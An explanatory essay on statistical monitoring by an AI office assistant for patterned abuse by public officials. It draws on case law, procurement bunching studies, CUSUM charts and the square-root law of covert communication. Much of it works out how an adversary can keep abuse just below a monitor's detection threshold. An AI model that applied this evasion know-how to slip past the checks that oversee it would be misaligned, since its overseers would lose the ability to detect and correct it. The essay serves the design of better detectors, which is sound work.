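# How officials can evade an AI assistant that watches for patterns of abuse, and which responses still work

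## What the assistant watches and how it raises a flag

Public officials decide who gets a building permit, which restaurant an inspector visits and whose accounts an auditor opens. An AI assistant in a government office drafts the letters for these decisions, finds the files and records the outcomes. Since most cases pass through it, the assistant can also compare them, which may reveal that an official treats certain people worse than everyone else, a pattern no single file would show. An official who knows about the comparison can try to evade it. Whether this works depends a good deal on what the assistant compares and how large a difference sets off an alarm.

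Few published accounts describe AI office assistants that watch for patterns of abuse and flag them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from older, related areas, such as police stop data, public procurement, records law and audits, and applies to an AI assistant only by analogy.

### Why one decision proves little

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) defines a discretionary power as one that leaves an authority "some degree of latitude" to choose among several legally admissible decisions. Under the Recommendation, an official may use such a power only for its intended purpose, may weigh only factors relevant to the case, and must avoid unfair discrimination.

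These limits are hard to enforce because they concern the official's reasons. An official might refuse permission for a roof terrace and cite the neighbours' loss of light. The refusal is lawful if that was the real reason, but not if the real reason was the applicant's letters to the local newspaper. The file may be identical in both cases, so a reviewer would see a decision that a conscientious official could have made.

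Patterned abuse is discrimination or retaliation that is visible only when decisions are compared across many files, because each decision is defensible alone. The target group is the people whom the official may be treating worse, such as critics or members of a minority.

A case from Miami illustrates this. Two businessmen had backed the opponent of Joe Carollo, a city commissioner, in the 2017 elections. WLRN (2023), a public radio station, reported that inspectors repeatedly checked their properties, including a bar and a taqueria on the same street, for code violations, and that police visited them too. A single code inspection of a bar is routine. After 24 days of trial, a federal jury found that Carollo had violated the owners' First Amendment rights, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court dismissed the appeal against the resulting $63.5 million judgment, according to Florida Politics'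 *Federal court rejects Joe Carollo appeal*.

The Miami owners knew they had been singled out, but often the people affected cannot know. In *New Jersey State Police Traffic Stops Analysis, 2009-21*, a report for the state's Attorney General, Ross (2023) examined 6,177,109 traffic stops. Compared with drivers stopped in darkness, those stopped in daylight were 2 percentage points more likely to be Black and 2.9 points more likely to be Hispanic. Troopers can more easily see who is driving in daylight. Neither a driver who was stopped nor a supervisor who read a hundred stop reports could have detected these differences.

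### Gonzalez v. Trevino

American courts have had to decide how far such comparisons count as evidence of retaliation. The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024).

In 2019, Sylvia Gonzalez won a council seat in Castle Hills, a small Texas town, and immediately helped gather signatures for a petition to remove the city manager. At the end of a heated two-day meeting, the petition turned up in her binder. She said she had not put it there on purpose. A private attorney who led the investigation concluded that she had probably violated a state law against removing government records, and a magistrate issued a warrant. Gonzalez spent an evening in jail before the district attorney dropped the charges. She then sued the mayor, the police chief and the attorney for retaliation.

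Her claim was difficult because she conceded that the police had probable cause. In Nieves v. Bartlett (2019), the Court had held that probable cause generally defeats a claim of retaliatory arrest. It left one narrow exception, for people who can show by objective evidence that the police arrested them but not others in a similar position who had not engaged in the same sort of protected speech. The Court's example was a vocal critic of the police who is arrested for jaywalking.

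Gonzalez reviewed ten years of charging data for the surrounding county to show that her case fit the exception. She said prosecutors had never used the law against someone for trying to steal a nonbinding or expressive document. She found 215 felony indictments, typically for using or making fake government identification, and the misdemeanor cases all involved things like false social security numbers and driver's licences. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, considered this irrelevant and required her to name people who had mishandled a petition in the same way and had not been arrested. The Supreme Court ruled that this requirement went too far. It held that the survey was a permissible type of evidence because the absence of any such arrest makes it more likely that officers had let similar conduct pass.

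The Court left it to the lower courts to decide whether this particular survey was strong enough, and they never did. In *Gonzalez v. Trevino*, issued on remand in August 2024, the Fifth Circuit sent the case to the district court without deciding the point, and the town settled in October 2025. The Texas Observer's *Castle Hills Settles ‘Retaliatory Arrest’ Case for $500,000* (2025) reports that the agreement also requires officials to take training on First Amendment retaliation, and that a council member said it was not an admission of wrongdoing. Wilson (2025), writing for the law firm that represented Gonzalez, says the Supreme Court agreed with her that the arrest was retaliation. That overstates the ruling, which was about what kind of evidence she could bring.

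In their concurring opinions, Justices Alito and Kavanaugh discussed which arrests to compare with Gonzalez's. A monitor's designers have to settle the same kind of question before they can compute anything. Alito warned that every arrest is the first of its kind if one defines it narrowly enough, so a court must decide how broadly to define it before a lack of earlier examples means anything. Kavanaugh thought Gonzalez had made the wrong comparison. In his view, people who take government records do get arrested, and her real argument was that she had taken this one by accident.

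Gonzalez compared a single adverse decision with a long record that contained no others like it. An office assistant would more often find a difference in rates, such as an official who sometimes turns down every kind of applicant but turns down critics somewhat more often. A difference in rates is weaker evidence about any one applicant but, given enough cases, can be much stronger evidence about the official.

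### What the assistant can do with a comparison

The monitor is the part of the assistant that compares decisions with one another and raises flags. When the figures look wrong, the assistant can respond in four ways. It can log the decisions and the deviation for someone to read later. It can flag the deviation to the official concerned. It can escalate, which means sending the flag to a person or body other than that official, such as an inspector general. It can also refuse to help with the next decision of the same kind. Some of these responses work much better than others against an official who expects them.

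*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2026, recommends that the United States require comprehensive logging of government AI use and designate the logs as federal records. It also recommends automated flags to oversight bodies, ideally something like a congressional committee or the courts that supervise foreign-intelligence surveillance. The paper reasons that bureaucrats and soldiers help hold a government to the law because they can refuse an unlawful order or delay carrying it out, and that the compliant AI systems that may replace them would remove that check. But AI systems also create records automatically, and other AI systems can search those records.

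Forethought's scheme, however, flags suspicious behaviour by the AI, and focuses mainly on the military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement. It would not flag an official who denies permits to critics if the assistant itself does nothing suspicious. The logs would still be useful because they would contain the raw data a monitor needs.

Police already use a related kind of system. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes Truleo, an American product that analyses police body-camera footage and flags moments when an officer may need guidance. Truleo reviews conduct on film, whereas the monitor would compare decisions, but the drawbacks the paper anticipates could arise in any office: wrong flags, missed misconduct, officers who follow rules rigidly when flexibility would be better, and commanders who use the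 tool unevenly. The paper also predicts that some "bad apples" will learn to game the system, and notes that the simplest way to do so is still to turn off the camera.

The systems that large police departments use to identify potential problem officers are closer in method. Ridgeway and MacDonald (2009), in *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates for Detecting Racial Bias*, built a statistical version using about 500,000 pedestrian stops that New York police made in 2006. It compares officers' decisions and flags individuals, which is essentially what the monitor does, but it isn't part of an assistant.

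### Computing a flag

Suppose a permit official decides 100 applications a year from local critics. The monitor needs a baseline, which is the rate of adverse decisions to expect for the target group if the official treated it like everyone else. If the baseline is a 20% denial rate, an even-handed official would deny about 20 of the 100 applications.

About 20, and rarely exactly 20. Some years bring more weak applications than others, and the count drifts up or down by luck alone. The standard deviation measures how far it typically drifts. For n yes-or-no decisions, each with probability p of a denial, it is

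√(n · p · (1 − p)) = √(100 · 0.2 · 0.8) = 4.

So 17 or 24 denials would not be unusual. The excess is the number of adverse decisions above the baseline, so an official who denies 29 critics has an excess of 9. The flag threshold is the size of deviation at which the monitor raises a flag. If the threshold is three standard deviations, the monitor raises a flag at 20 + 3 · 4 = 32 denials, an excess of 12.

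Now suppose the official is slightly biased and denies critics' applications at a true rate of 28%. The typical year brings 28 denials, which is 8 more than the baseline, or two standard deviations above it. The monitor treats this as normal variation and raises no flag, even though eight people a year lose a permit that an even-handed official would have granted them. It could detect the bias only if somebody lowered the threshold or added several years together, as cumulative tests do.

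The U.S. Supreme Court used this formula in Castaneda v. Partida (1977), a case about a Texas county whose population was 79.1% Mexican-American. Over eleven years, officials had summoned 870 people for grand jury service, of whom 339 were Mexican-American. A random draw would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the actual number was about 29 standard deviations too low. The Court noted that, for large samples, a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random.

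The Court held that the disparity created a presumption of intentional discrimination, which the state then had to rebut. The state could have called the officials who picked the jurors to explain their method, but it called none of them and lost. The justices added that such a disparity might have an innocent explanation in some other case. A flag is likewise best read as a reason to ask the official for an explanation, not as proof that the official did anything wrong.

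Small numbers also make abuse harder to detect. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a prisoner wanted the Fourth Circuit to look at the grand jury of a single year, the only one in which the same three jury commissioners had served together. The court found one year's figures too small a sample to support an inference of discrimination and examined the whole period. A permit official who sees 100 critics a year provides a fairly large sample by comparison. With 10 critics a year and the same baseline, the expected number of denials is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.3, so an assistant that flags deviations of three standard deviations would not raise a flag until the sixth denial, at triple the normal rate.

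The formula also assumes that the applications are independent. If fifteen of the critics live in one building and apply for the same kind of balcony, one honest judgment about balconies decides all fifteen cases, and the count will vary by much more than 4 in either direction.

### Where the baseline comes from

The discussion so far has assumed the 20% figure. In a real office someone has to estimate it, and the obvious source is the denial rate for all other applicants. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) explains why this can mislead. A bank that lends to white applicants more often than to minority applicants may be biased, or the two groups may differ in income and credit history. Ideally, one would compare similarly qualified people, but that requires detailed data on each of them, which often do not exist. This is called the qualified pool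 or denominator problem.

At the permit office, perhaps the critics became critics because they own old houses in a conservation area, where the rules are strict and honest officials refuse more often. Suppose an honest official would deny 25% of their applications. The monitor's threshold is still 32 denials, based on a 20% denial rate. An honest official's chance of reaching 32 in a year then rises from about 0.3% to about 7%, so the monitor would flag about 70 of every thousand honest officials in that position for applying the conservation rules. The monitor can also miss abuse. If the critics file unusually careful applications and an honest official would refuse only 15%, a 20% denial rate is already abuse, but the monitor would not flag it.

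The same dispute arose in the Texas grand jury case but did not change the result. The Chief Justice, in dissent, wanted to count only people eligible to serve, with an allowance for literacy. The majority tried a version of this by counting only county residents aged 25 and over with at least some schooling, of whom 65% were Mexican-American, compared with 79.1% of the whole population. On that baseline the shortfall drops from 29 standard deviations to about 16, which is still far too large to be chance. Gross discrimination can be detected even with a rough baseline, but an excess of 8 denials in 100 cannot, because an error of five percentage points in the baseline would account for most of it.

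One remedy is to compare officials with each other. In the policing literature, an internal benchmark compares each officer's stops with those of colleagues who patrol the same area at the same time, so that differences between neighbourhoods and shifts don't distort the result. In the permit office, the monitor would compare the official with colleagues who handle the same kind of application from the same district. This method can miss hostility that colleagues share, because their behaviour raises the baseline along with the official's own count. In New Jersey, Ross found the daylight disparity across nearly all of the force's troops, so a trooper who stops minority drivers at the same inflated rate as the rest of the troop would look normal by comparison.

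His own solution was to look for conditions in which the same officers could not see whom they were stopping. No reliable data exist on who is driving on a given road, so he had no external baseline. But because the sun sets at different times over the year, a given clock time between roughly 4:30 and 9:00 in the evening is light in one season and dark in another, and he could compare stops made at the same time of day in light and in darkness. Restricting the data to moving violations in that window left 663,916 stops. The method assumes that only the visibility of the driver's race changes between light and dark, so he left out offences such as broken lights. A permit office could do something similar by having officials decide some applications with the applicant's name removed.

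Another approach is to compare the outcomes of the decisions. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more reliably than its white borrowers, the bank may be accepting only exceptionally safe minority applicants. This outcome test also has a flaw. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) illustrates it with two imaginary groups. The bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, regardless of group. In one group 71% of borrowers repay and in the other 64%, only because the first contains more very safe applicants. The outcome test would wrongly indicate that the bank had held the first group to a stricter standard.

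They propose requiring both signs at once: the group gets fewer approvals, and its approved cases turn out better. Suppose an official applies one standard to everybody. If the target group's applications are stronger on the whole, the group will not get fewer approvals. If they are weaker on the whole, the approved ones will not turn out better than other people's. So if both signs appear, the official is holding the target group to a higher standard.

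The proof needs one assumption about the official's estimate, from the file, of the chance that a case will turn out well. As that estimate rises, the target group's share of the cases at that level must either always rise or always fall. The assumption fails when the official can tell good cases from bad much more easily in one group than in the other, and Gaebler and Goel construct an example where an unbiased lender then shows both signs. They found that the assumption held approximately in data from lending, law school admissions, bail and police stops. They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found evidence of widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. The New Jersey figures show the same pattern. Given the reason for the stop, troopers searched Black and Hispanic motorists more often than white ones, and those searches found something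 less often.

The combined test is attractive for an office monitor when the results of decisions can be scored later. Inspections qualify because an inspector either finds a violation or does not. Building permits may also qualify if the finished building has to pass a check. But many discretionary decisions leave nothing to score, since nobody can say, for example, whether a street party that the city refused would have gone well. In those cases the monitor has to go back to comparing rates, and people can dispute the baseline.

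### Why the threshold is high

The monitor flags officials who land three or more standard deviations above the baseline. A threshold of two would have caught the permit official in a typical year, but it would also raise many more false alarms, which are flags on officials who did nothing wrong. Under the usual normal approximation for counts like these, about 2.3% of honest officials land two or more standard deviations above the baseline in a given year, and a little over 0.1% land three or more above it. With 1,000 honest officials, that means about 23 false alarms a year at the lower threshold and one or two at the higher. Exact binomial figures, which suit whole numbers of denials better, are slightly higher.

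| Flag threshold | Denials needed | False alarms a year among 1,000 honest officials | Chance per year of flagging an official who denies at 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 28 | 23 (exact count: 34) | about 54% |
| Three standard deviations | 32 | 1 to 2 (exact count: 3) | about 22% |

How bad this is depends on how many officials are abusing their power. Suppose 10 in 1,000 are, all at the 28% rate. At two standard deviations, the monitor flags about five of them and about 34 honest officials, so roughly seven in eight flags are wrong. At three standard deviations, it flags about two of the ten and three honest officials. Whoever receives the flags would much prefer the second list, even though it misses eight of the ten abusers.

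*Audits as Evidence* (2019) studies how an auditor should decide which employers to investigate for discrimination. It shows that when nearly all of those tested are innocent, the vast majority of investigations prompted by ordinary significance tests are false accusations. Instead of using a fixed number of standard deviations, statisticians can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The threshold then adjusts to the evidence and becomes stricter where abuse is rare.

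Judges have favored high thresholds for similar reasons. In the U.S. Supreme Court case about the Castle Hills arrest, Justice Alito wrote that an allegation about an officer's state of mind is easy to make and hard to disprove, and that a driver with an anti-police bumper sticker could blame the sticker for any traffic stop. Alito therefore wanted a plaintiff with a survey like Gonzalez's to meet a very high standard. A monitor that flagged every official who had an unlucky year would create the same problem inside the office, and people would probably stop reading the flags over time.

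A careful method can flag very few officers. In the New York study, Ridgeway and MacDonald adjusted for differences in the stops each officer made and used the false discovery rate to decide whom to flag. Of nearly 3,000 officers regularly involved in pedestrian stops, they flagged 15. Black and Hispanic people made up a substantially larger fraction of each flagged officer's stops than the benchmark predicted. The method doesn't count officers who discriminated too little to stand out.

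## Spreading the abuse over time

Several years of decisions can reveal a bias too small to detect in one. The permit official who denies 28% of critics' applications instead of 20% is typically two standard deviations above the baseline in a year, one short of the flag threshold. After four such years, the official has decided 400 of these applications and denied about 112, against a baseline of 80. The standard deviation for 400 decisions is √(400 · 0.2 · 0.8) = 8, so the excess of 32 is four standard deviations, and the monitor raises a flag.

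Pooling works because the excess grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Four times as many decisions bring four times the excess but only twice the standard deviation. At a steady 28%, the excess typically reaches three standard deviations after 225 decisions, or a little over two years. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the more extreme example of a company that accepts two-thirds of the applicants from one group and one-third from another. A few interviews would not reveal this, but if the ratios still hold after 1,000 decisions, one can argue that the process is biased.

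The office loses this advantage if the monitor restarts its count every January. The official then faces four separate yearly tests, each with about a 22% chance of a flag, and has about a 37% chance of passing all four. With a single test of the four-year total, the same official would have about a 17% chance of passing. The single test would also wrongly flag about 2 in 1,000 honest officials, compared with about 12 in 1,000 for the four yearly tests combined.

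These figures assume that someone checks the pooled total once, at the end of the fourth year. If the monitor checks after every decision, an honest official's total will eventually cross, by chance, any line drawn at a fixed number of standard deviations. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem for automated decision systems, and its method would also suit a permit office. A hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and, before each new pair of decisions, bets part of the money that the critic will fare worse than the other applicant. If the official treats both groups alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $100 is at most 1%. The office can therefore check after every decision and flag the official if the gambler's money reaches $100. The flag comes somewhat later than it would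 with a single well-timed check.

### How much abuse a running total allows

A running total cannot rule out small abuses, but it limits them. Suppose the official keeps the excess at or below two standard deviations of the total so far, which leaves one standard deviation for bad luck before the total triggers a flag. After m decisions the standard deviation is 0.4√m, so the excess can be at most 0.8√m.

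| Decisions about critics | Baseline denials | Standard deviation | Largest excess | Excess as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 8% |
| 400 | 80 | 8 | 16 | 4% |
| 1,600 | 320 | 16 | 32 | 2% |

Over the sixteen years it takes to decide 1,600 applications, this official would wrongly deny 32 critics, compared with 128 at a constant 28%. The abuse can continue indefinitely, but only at a falling rate. Eight of the 32 wrongful denials come in the first year, and only 16 in the last twelve years together. A higher or lower threshold changes the 0.8 but not the square root. A test that allows constant checking, such as the gambler's, would let the official wrongly deny slightly more critics, because its line has to rise a little faster than √m.

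### The square-root law of covert communication

Engineers who study hidden radio messages have found the same limit. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) consider a sender, Alice, who transmits to Bob while a warden, Willie, tries to tell whether he is hearing a message or only noise. They proved that Alice can send on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel. If she tries to send more, then as n grows, either Willie will almost certainly detect her or Bob won't be able to decode the message reliably. The total number of bits she can send keeps growing with n, but the number per use falls towards zero.

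A weak signal gives Willie evidence in proportion to the square of its power. The evidence adds up over n uses of the channel, so Alice can hold the total constant only by reducing her power in proportion to 1/√n. The permit case works the same way. If the official halves the rate of wrongful denials, each decision yields a quarter of the evidence, so the monitor needs four times as many decisions to reach the same confidence.

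Bali, Bailey and colleagues (2025) tested the law with real equipment in *Experimental Validation of Provably Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio*. Their radios could not transmit at arbitrarily low power, so the team sent pulses of fixed strength in a few randomly chosen time slots and reduced the share of slots used in proportion to 1/√n. This method is closer to what an official in the permit office could do, since the official cannot deny someone 2% of a permit and can only keep the abuse small by treating a small share of applicants unfairly.

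The analogy has limits. Alice needs a receiver who can decode her message and a secret shared with him in advance, but the official needs neither, because the applicant loses the permit anyway. These models also treat radio noise as independent from one moment to the next, while applications often come in batches that raise the same issue. Finally, Willie only has to establish that Alice is transmitting, whereas an official may have a good explanation for an unusual total.

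One refinement of the law carries over well. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, let Willie first subtract everything in the signal that he can explain from public information. They show that Alice's room for hiding depends on the variation that remains after this. Suppose 80 of the 100 yearly applications from critics are routine, with an honest denial rate of 5%, and 20 conflict with the zoning plan, with an honest denial rate of 80%. The baseline is still 20 denials. But if the monitor counts the two kinds separately, the standard deviation falls from 4 to

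√(80 · 0.05 · 0.95 + 20 · 0.8 · 0.2) ≈ 2.6,

and an excess of 8 slightly exceeds three standard deviations within a single year. Better information about the files can thus do as much as several more years of waiting.

### The CUSUM chart

A running total reacts slowly when an official turns hostile late. An official who switches to a 28% denial rate after 1,600 fair permit decisions would typically make about 720 more decisions before the excess of denials reached three standard deviations, because the fair years dilute it. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, avoids this dilution.

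1. The office chooses two rates for the chart to tell apart, here 20% and 28%.
2. The sum starts at zero. Each denial adds ln(0.28/0.20) = 0.336, because a denial is 1.4 times as likely from the biased official as from an honest one. Each approval subtracts ln(0.80/0.72) = 0.105, because an approval is somewhat likelier from an honest official.
3. Whenever the sum would fall below zero, the monitor sets it to zero, so that earlier fairness earns the official no credit.
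4. The monitor raises a flag when the sum reaches 5.

At a 20% denial rate the sum tends to fall by 0.017 per decision and so stays near zero. At 28% it tends to rise by 0.28 · 0.336 − 0.72 · 0.105 ≈ 0.0184. Dividing 5 by 0.0184 gives roughly 270 decisions, which would include about 22 excess denials. The actual average is lower, because the floor at zero cuts off the dips. A standard approximation, for an alarm level h, is

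(h + e^(−h) − 1) / 0.0184.

*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that this formula becomes exact as the two rates approach each other. With h = 5, the formula gives about 220 decisions and 17 or 18 excess denials.

The matching formula for an honest official gives about 8,400 decisions between false alarms. That is 84 years of work for one person, but 1,000 honest officials would produce about 12 false alarms a year. Raising the alarm level to 6.35 reduces this to three a year, the same as the yearly test at three standard deviations. The chart then takes about 290 decisions, or nearly three years, to catch the official who denies at 28%, while the yearly test takes about four and a half years on average.

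The chart is worse at detecting a smaller bias. At a denial rate of about 23.8%, the additions and subtractions cancel out, and below that rate the sum doesn't rise steadily. A run of denials can still push the sum to the alarm level, and this happens more often than with an honest official, but such an alarm looks much like a false one. The office should therefore also keep a full running total, where a small excess keeps adding up. At a rate of 23%, 1,600 decisions produce 48 excess denials, which is three standard deviations.

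### An official who knows the settings

Analyses of CUSUM charts usually assume a bias of fixed size. In that case, an office can make false alarms much rarer with little added delay in detection, because the time to detection grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Ramtin and colleagues study a "covert adversary" who knows how often the chart gives false alarms and chooses a small bias accordingly. If the bias shrinks fast enough as false alarms become rarer, the time to detection grows in proportion to the time between false alarms. The chart then becomes nearly useless, because it takes about as long to flag the adversary as to flag an honest official by mistake.

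The harm remains limited, however. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) measure damage as the size of the bias multiplied by the time until detection in a companion paper on continuous monitoring, *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. They find that the most damage an adversary can do grows with the square root of the time between false alarms. For a permit office with 8,400 decisions between false alarms, their formulas give a maximum of just under 30 excess denials on average, whatever pace the official chooses. An official at 28% manages 17 or 18, so spreading the abuse over a longer time would less than double the harm.

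This assumes the chart is tuned to the official's actual rate. The office does not know that rate, so it would have to run several charts tuned to different rates, and each would add some false alarms.

### Errors in the baseline

All these limits depend on a correct baseline. Suppose an honest official would deny 20% of critics' applications, but the monitor's baseline is 22%. An official who denies 22% matches the baseline exactly while wrongly denying 32 critics in 1,600 decisions, or 200 in 10,000. Pooling more decisions will not reveal this excess, which grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

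The opposite error harms honest officials. If the correct rate is 22% and the monitor uses 20%, an honest official's apparent excess reaches three standard deviations after 3,600 decisions. Further data would make the mistaken flag look more convincing. An accurate baseline therefore matters more with pooled data than in a yearly test, where an error of two percentage points hardly mattered.

Errors of this size are easy to make. A baseline estimated from 1,000 applications has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from chance alone. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) reports that, even with 1,000 observations, errors in the estimated baseline substantially change how long a CUSUM chart runs between false alarms. A larger sample reduces the chance error but doesn't remove real differences between the groups, such as the critics' old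 houses in the conservation area.

Radio engineers have the same difficulty. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, use "wall" to mean a signal strength below which small errors in the model of the noise defeat a detector however long it listens. Under such uncertainty, the square-root law can fail and a sender may be able to hide a constant rate of bits. But He, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, point out that this result assumes the worst case for the warden, which a sender can't count on. When they average over the errors a warden is likely to make, the hidden rate again falls towards zero as the sender demands a smaller and smaller risk of detection. An official who relies on a faulty baseline takes a similar risk, because the error may instead make the abuse easier to detect.

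An office can monitor an official's record without an outside baseline. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes a method that splits a yes-or-no record at every possible point, compares the earlier part with the later part, and raises an alarm if the largest difference is too great to be luck. In simulations this did about as well as the best CUSUM chart, which requires the rates before and after the change. But the method detects only changes, and the record of an official who was biased from the first day has no fair period for comparison. The same problem arises if the office takes the baseline from an official's first year, as *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) does for a simulated hospital, because any bias in that year becomes part of the baseline.

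The office can instead allow for a two-point error in its baseline and flag only an excess that is clearly larger. This protects honest officials but lets a dishonest one add two wrongful denials per hundred decisions without being flagged. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), which tests automated systems against a similar tolerance, finds that the evidence remains ambiguous for those close to the limit. A better baseline would help more than a wider tolerance, and the office could get one by assigning files to officials at random. Differences between applicants would then no longer explain differences between officials, although this too would miss hostility that colleagues share.

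### A single critic

An official who wants to harm one important critic may need only one decision, which leaves no other decisions to pool with it. On the CUSUM chart, a single denial adds 0.336 to a sum that has to reach 5 to trigger a flag. No choice of threshold would help, because any test that flagged one denial would flag every official.

The evidence then has to come from the circumstances of the decision, most obviously its timing. A denial in the week after a critic's speech looks suspicious, but the official can wait until the connection is less obvious. American courts have long had to decide how much a delay should count in the official's favour.

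In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a school district transferred an employee who had filed discrimination charges and later sued. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an employee who relies on timing alone must show that the complaint and the employer's action were "very close" in time, and it cited cases in which three or four months was too long. The transfer came 20 months after the charges, a gap that by itself suggested no causal link. It came soon after the lawsuit, but the supervisor had mentioned the plan one day before the district received the papers, and the Court ruled that an employer may go ahead with a step it was already considering. The date on which an official first considered an action can therefore decide a case, and an assistant's log may contain that date.

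In *Coszalter v. City of Salem*, Judge Fletcher (2003) refused to set a fixed time limit for inferring retaliation, because officials could wait it out. The case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Three sewer workers in Oregon had reported sewage spills and contaminated soil to regulators and the press. They said the city responded over nearly four years with reassignments, investigations, reprimands, a pay cut and a dismissal, and that it skipped the usual public recognition when one of them received his ten-year award.

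The lower court had examined these acts one by one, dismissed most as too minor, and found that for the rest, gaps of three, five and eight months were too long to suggest retaliation. The appeals court reversed on both points. It held that the alleged acts together amounted to a severe and sustained campaign, and that gaps of three to eight months could easily support an inference of retaliation. Fletcher wrote that under a fixed limit "well-advised retaliators will simply wait until that period has passed", and that others might wait until the victim is especially vulnerable. The court left it to a trial to decide whether the city had retaliated.

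A monitor could also combine acts by person, as the court did. A count of permit denials may include only one decision about a particular critic, but a count of everything the office did to that person might also include an inspection, a fee and a long delay. The Ninth Circuit (2018) later faulted another lower court for separately weighing each incident in a mayor's alleged harassment of a critic. However, combining acts by person produces its own false alarms, because in a city of many thousands some residents will have a run of bad luck with the permit office, and a few of them will also have criticised it.

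Delay still helps an official when the victim has no evidence besides timing. The Ninth Circuit (2008) rejected a claim that rested on timing alone because nine months had passed. Pospis Law's *Title VII Retaliation Claim Properly Dismissed; Temporal Proximity Not Shown* (2025) describes a similar result for a gap of about a year. Under *Coszalter*, a victim can also show a retaliatory motive with evidence that the employer expressed opposition to what the victim said or gave a false explanation for the decision.

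The Ninth Circuit's *Hasz v. State of Arizona* (2026) shows how such evidence can make up for a long delay. Arizona's prison department dismissed two employees nine and eleven months after they complained about prison conditions, and the court allowed their claims to proceed. Soon after the complaints, the department had moved both men to the same unit on the same day, although that unit had no open lieutenant's post for one of them. The department cited an incident in which the men had used force as a reason for the dismissals. According to the men, the original report found the force justified, and the department later circulated a version that reached the opposite conclusion. The department also cited their disciplinary records, which it had tolerated until they spoke out. The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent, and the department can still show that it would have dismissed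 them anyway.

An office assistant could preserve much of this evidence, including the dates of the transfers, the earlier version of the report and how the office had treated the same conduct before. But the office would have to keep those records longer than an official is willing to wait.

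## Known thresholds, random audits and what officials do in response

To keep the excess just below the flag threshold, an official has to know or guess where the threshold is. There is little evidence on officials who know an AI monitor's settings, but economists have long studied a similar situation in public procurement. Procurement laws set public thresholds for contract value, above which an official has to use a slower and more open procedure. The official who wants to buy something usually also writes the cost estimate that determines which procedure applies.

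### Bunching below a published limit

Contracts often pile up just below such a limit, with a gap just above it. Economists call this bunching. If officials ignored the limit, there would be about as many contracts slightly below it as slightly above it. To measure bunching, economists count the contracts in narrow bands of value, fit a smooth curve to the bands some distance from the limit, and extend the curve across the limit. The excess is the number of contracts in the pile minus the number expected from the curve.

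Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, did this for Colombia, using procurement records from 2015 to 2026. They found about 57,700 purchases in the last five percent of values below the limit for the simplest procedure, where the curve predicts about 8,000. At a higher limit, above which the default is an open tender, the excess was smaller, at 3,157 purchases, but made up 63% of those just below the limit.

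Some of this bunching could come from a preference for round numbers. Colombia's rules make this possible to check, because each public body's limits depend on its budget and rise every January with the minimum wage, by between 3.5% and 23% a year, while round numbers stay the same. The bunching moved with the limit, and there was none at the previous year's limit. Consulting contracts, which have to go through the same contest at any value above the lower limit, showed no bunching at the tender limit. Some other purchases that the limits don't affect did show a little, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño conclude that perhaps a tenth of the bunching comes from officials who use the limit as a convenient figure.

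Changing a published threshold every year is therefore unlikely to achieve much, because officials read the new figure and adjust. Civio (2020), a Spanish investigative organisation, found a yearly contract to run the ornamental fountains at a royal site near Segovia that cost €17,999.99 in both 2017 and 2018. After the limit for such contracts fell, the price dropped to €14,900.

### Shaving a contract and splitting it

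The fountain contract is an example of shaving, in which an official lowers the value of a single purchase until it fits under the limit. An official can also use splitting, which divides one purchase into several contracts that each fit. Open Contracting Partnership's *Divide and conquer* describes a kitchen renovation at an air base in Zaragoza, where the limit was €15,000 and the authorities divided €49,000 of supplies into six small contracts.

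In *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025) explain how to tell shaving a contract's value from splitting the contract in the data. Suppose the limit is $7,112 and an official needs something that costs $7,250. The official can shave the value by writing down $6,900, or split the purchase into two contracts of about $4,000 each. Shaving moves a contract from just above the limit to just below it, so the pile of contracts below the limit should be the same size as the gap above it. Splitting adds contracts, can draw on purchases far above the limit, and may produce pieces too small to form a pile near it. They note that splitting is illegal in Colombia but shaving is not.

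Their data cover about 120,000 contracts of national bodies between 2018 and March 2024. To estimate what officials would have done without a limit, they compared bodies with similar budgets that happened to fall into different legal categories and so had different limits. At the lower limit, the pile was 60% of the comparison group's contracts in that range and the gap was 57%, a near match that points to shaving. At the upper limit, the pile was 27% and the gap 48%. They attribute this mismatch partly to splitting and partly to purchases officials gave up.

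They also searched for split contracts directly. Their program grouped contracts of the same type from the same buyer if the dates were within seven days, the durations were similar and the values differed by less than 30%. They call this method naive because a more sophisticated official could vary the sizes or spread the dates further apart.

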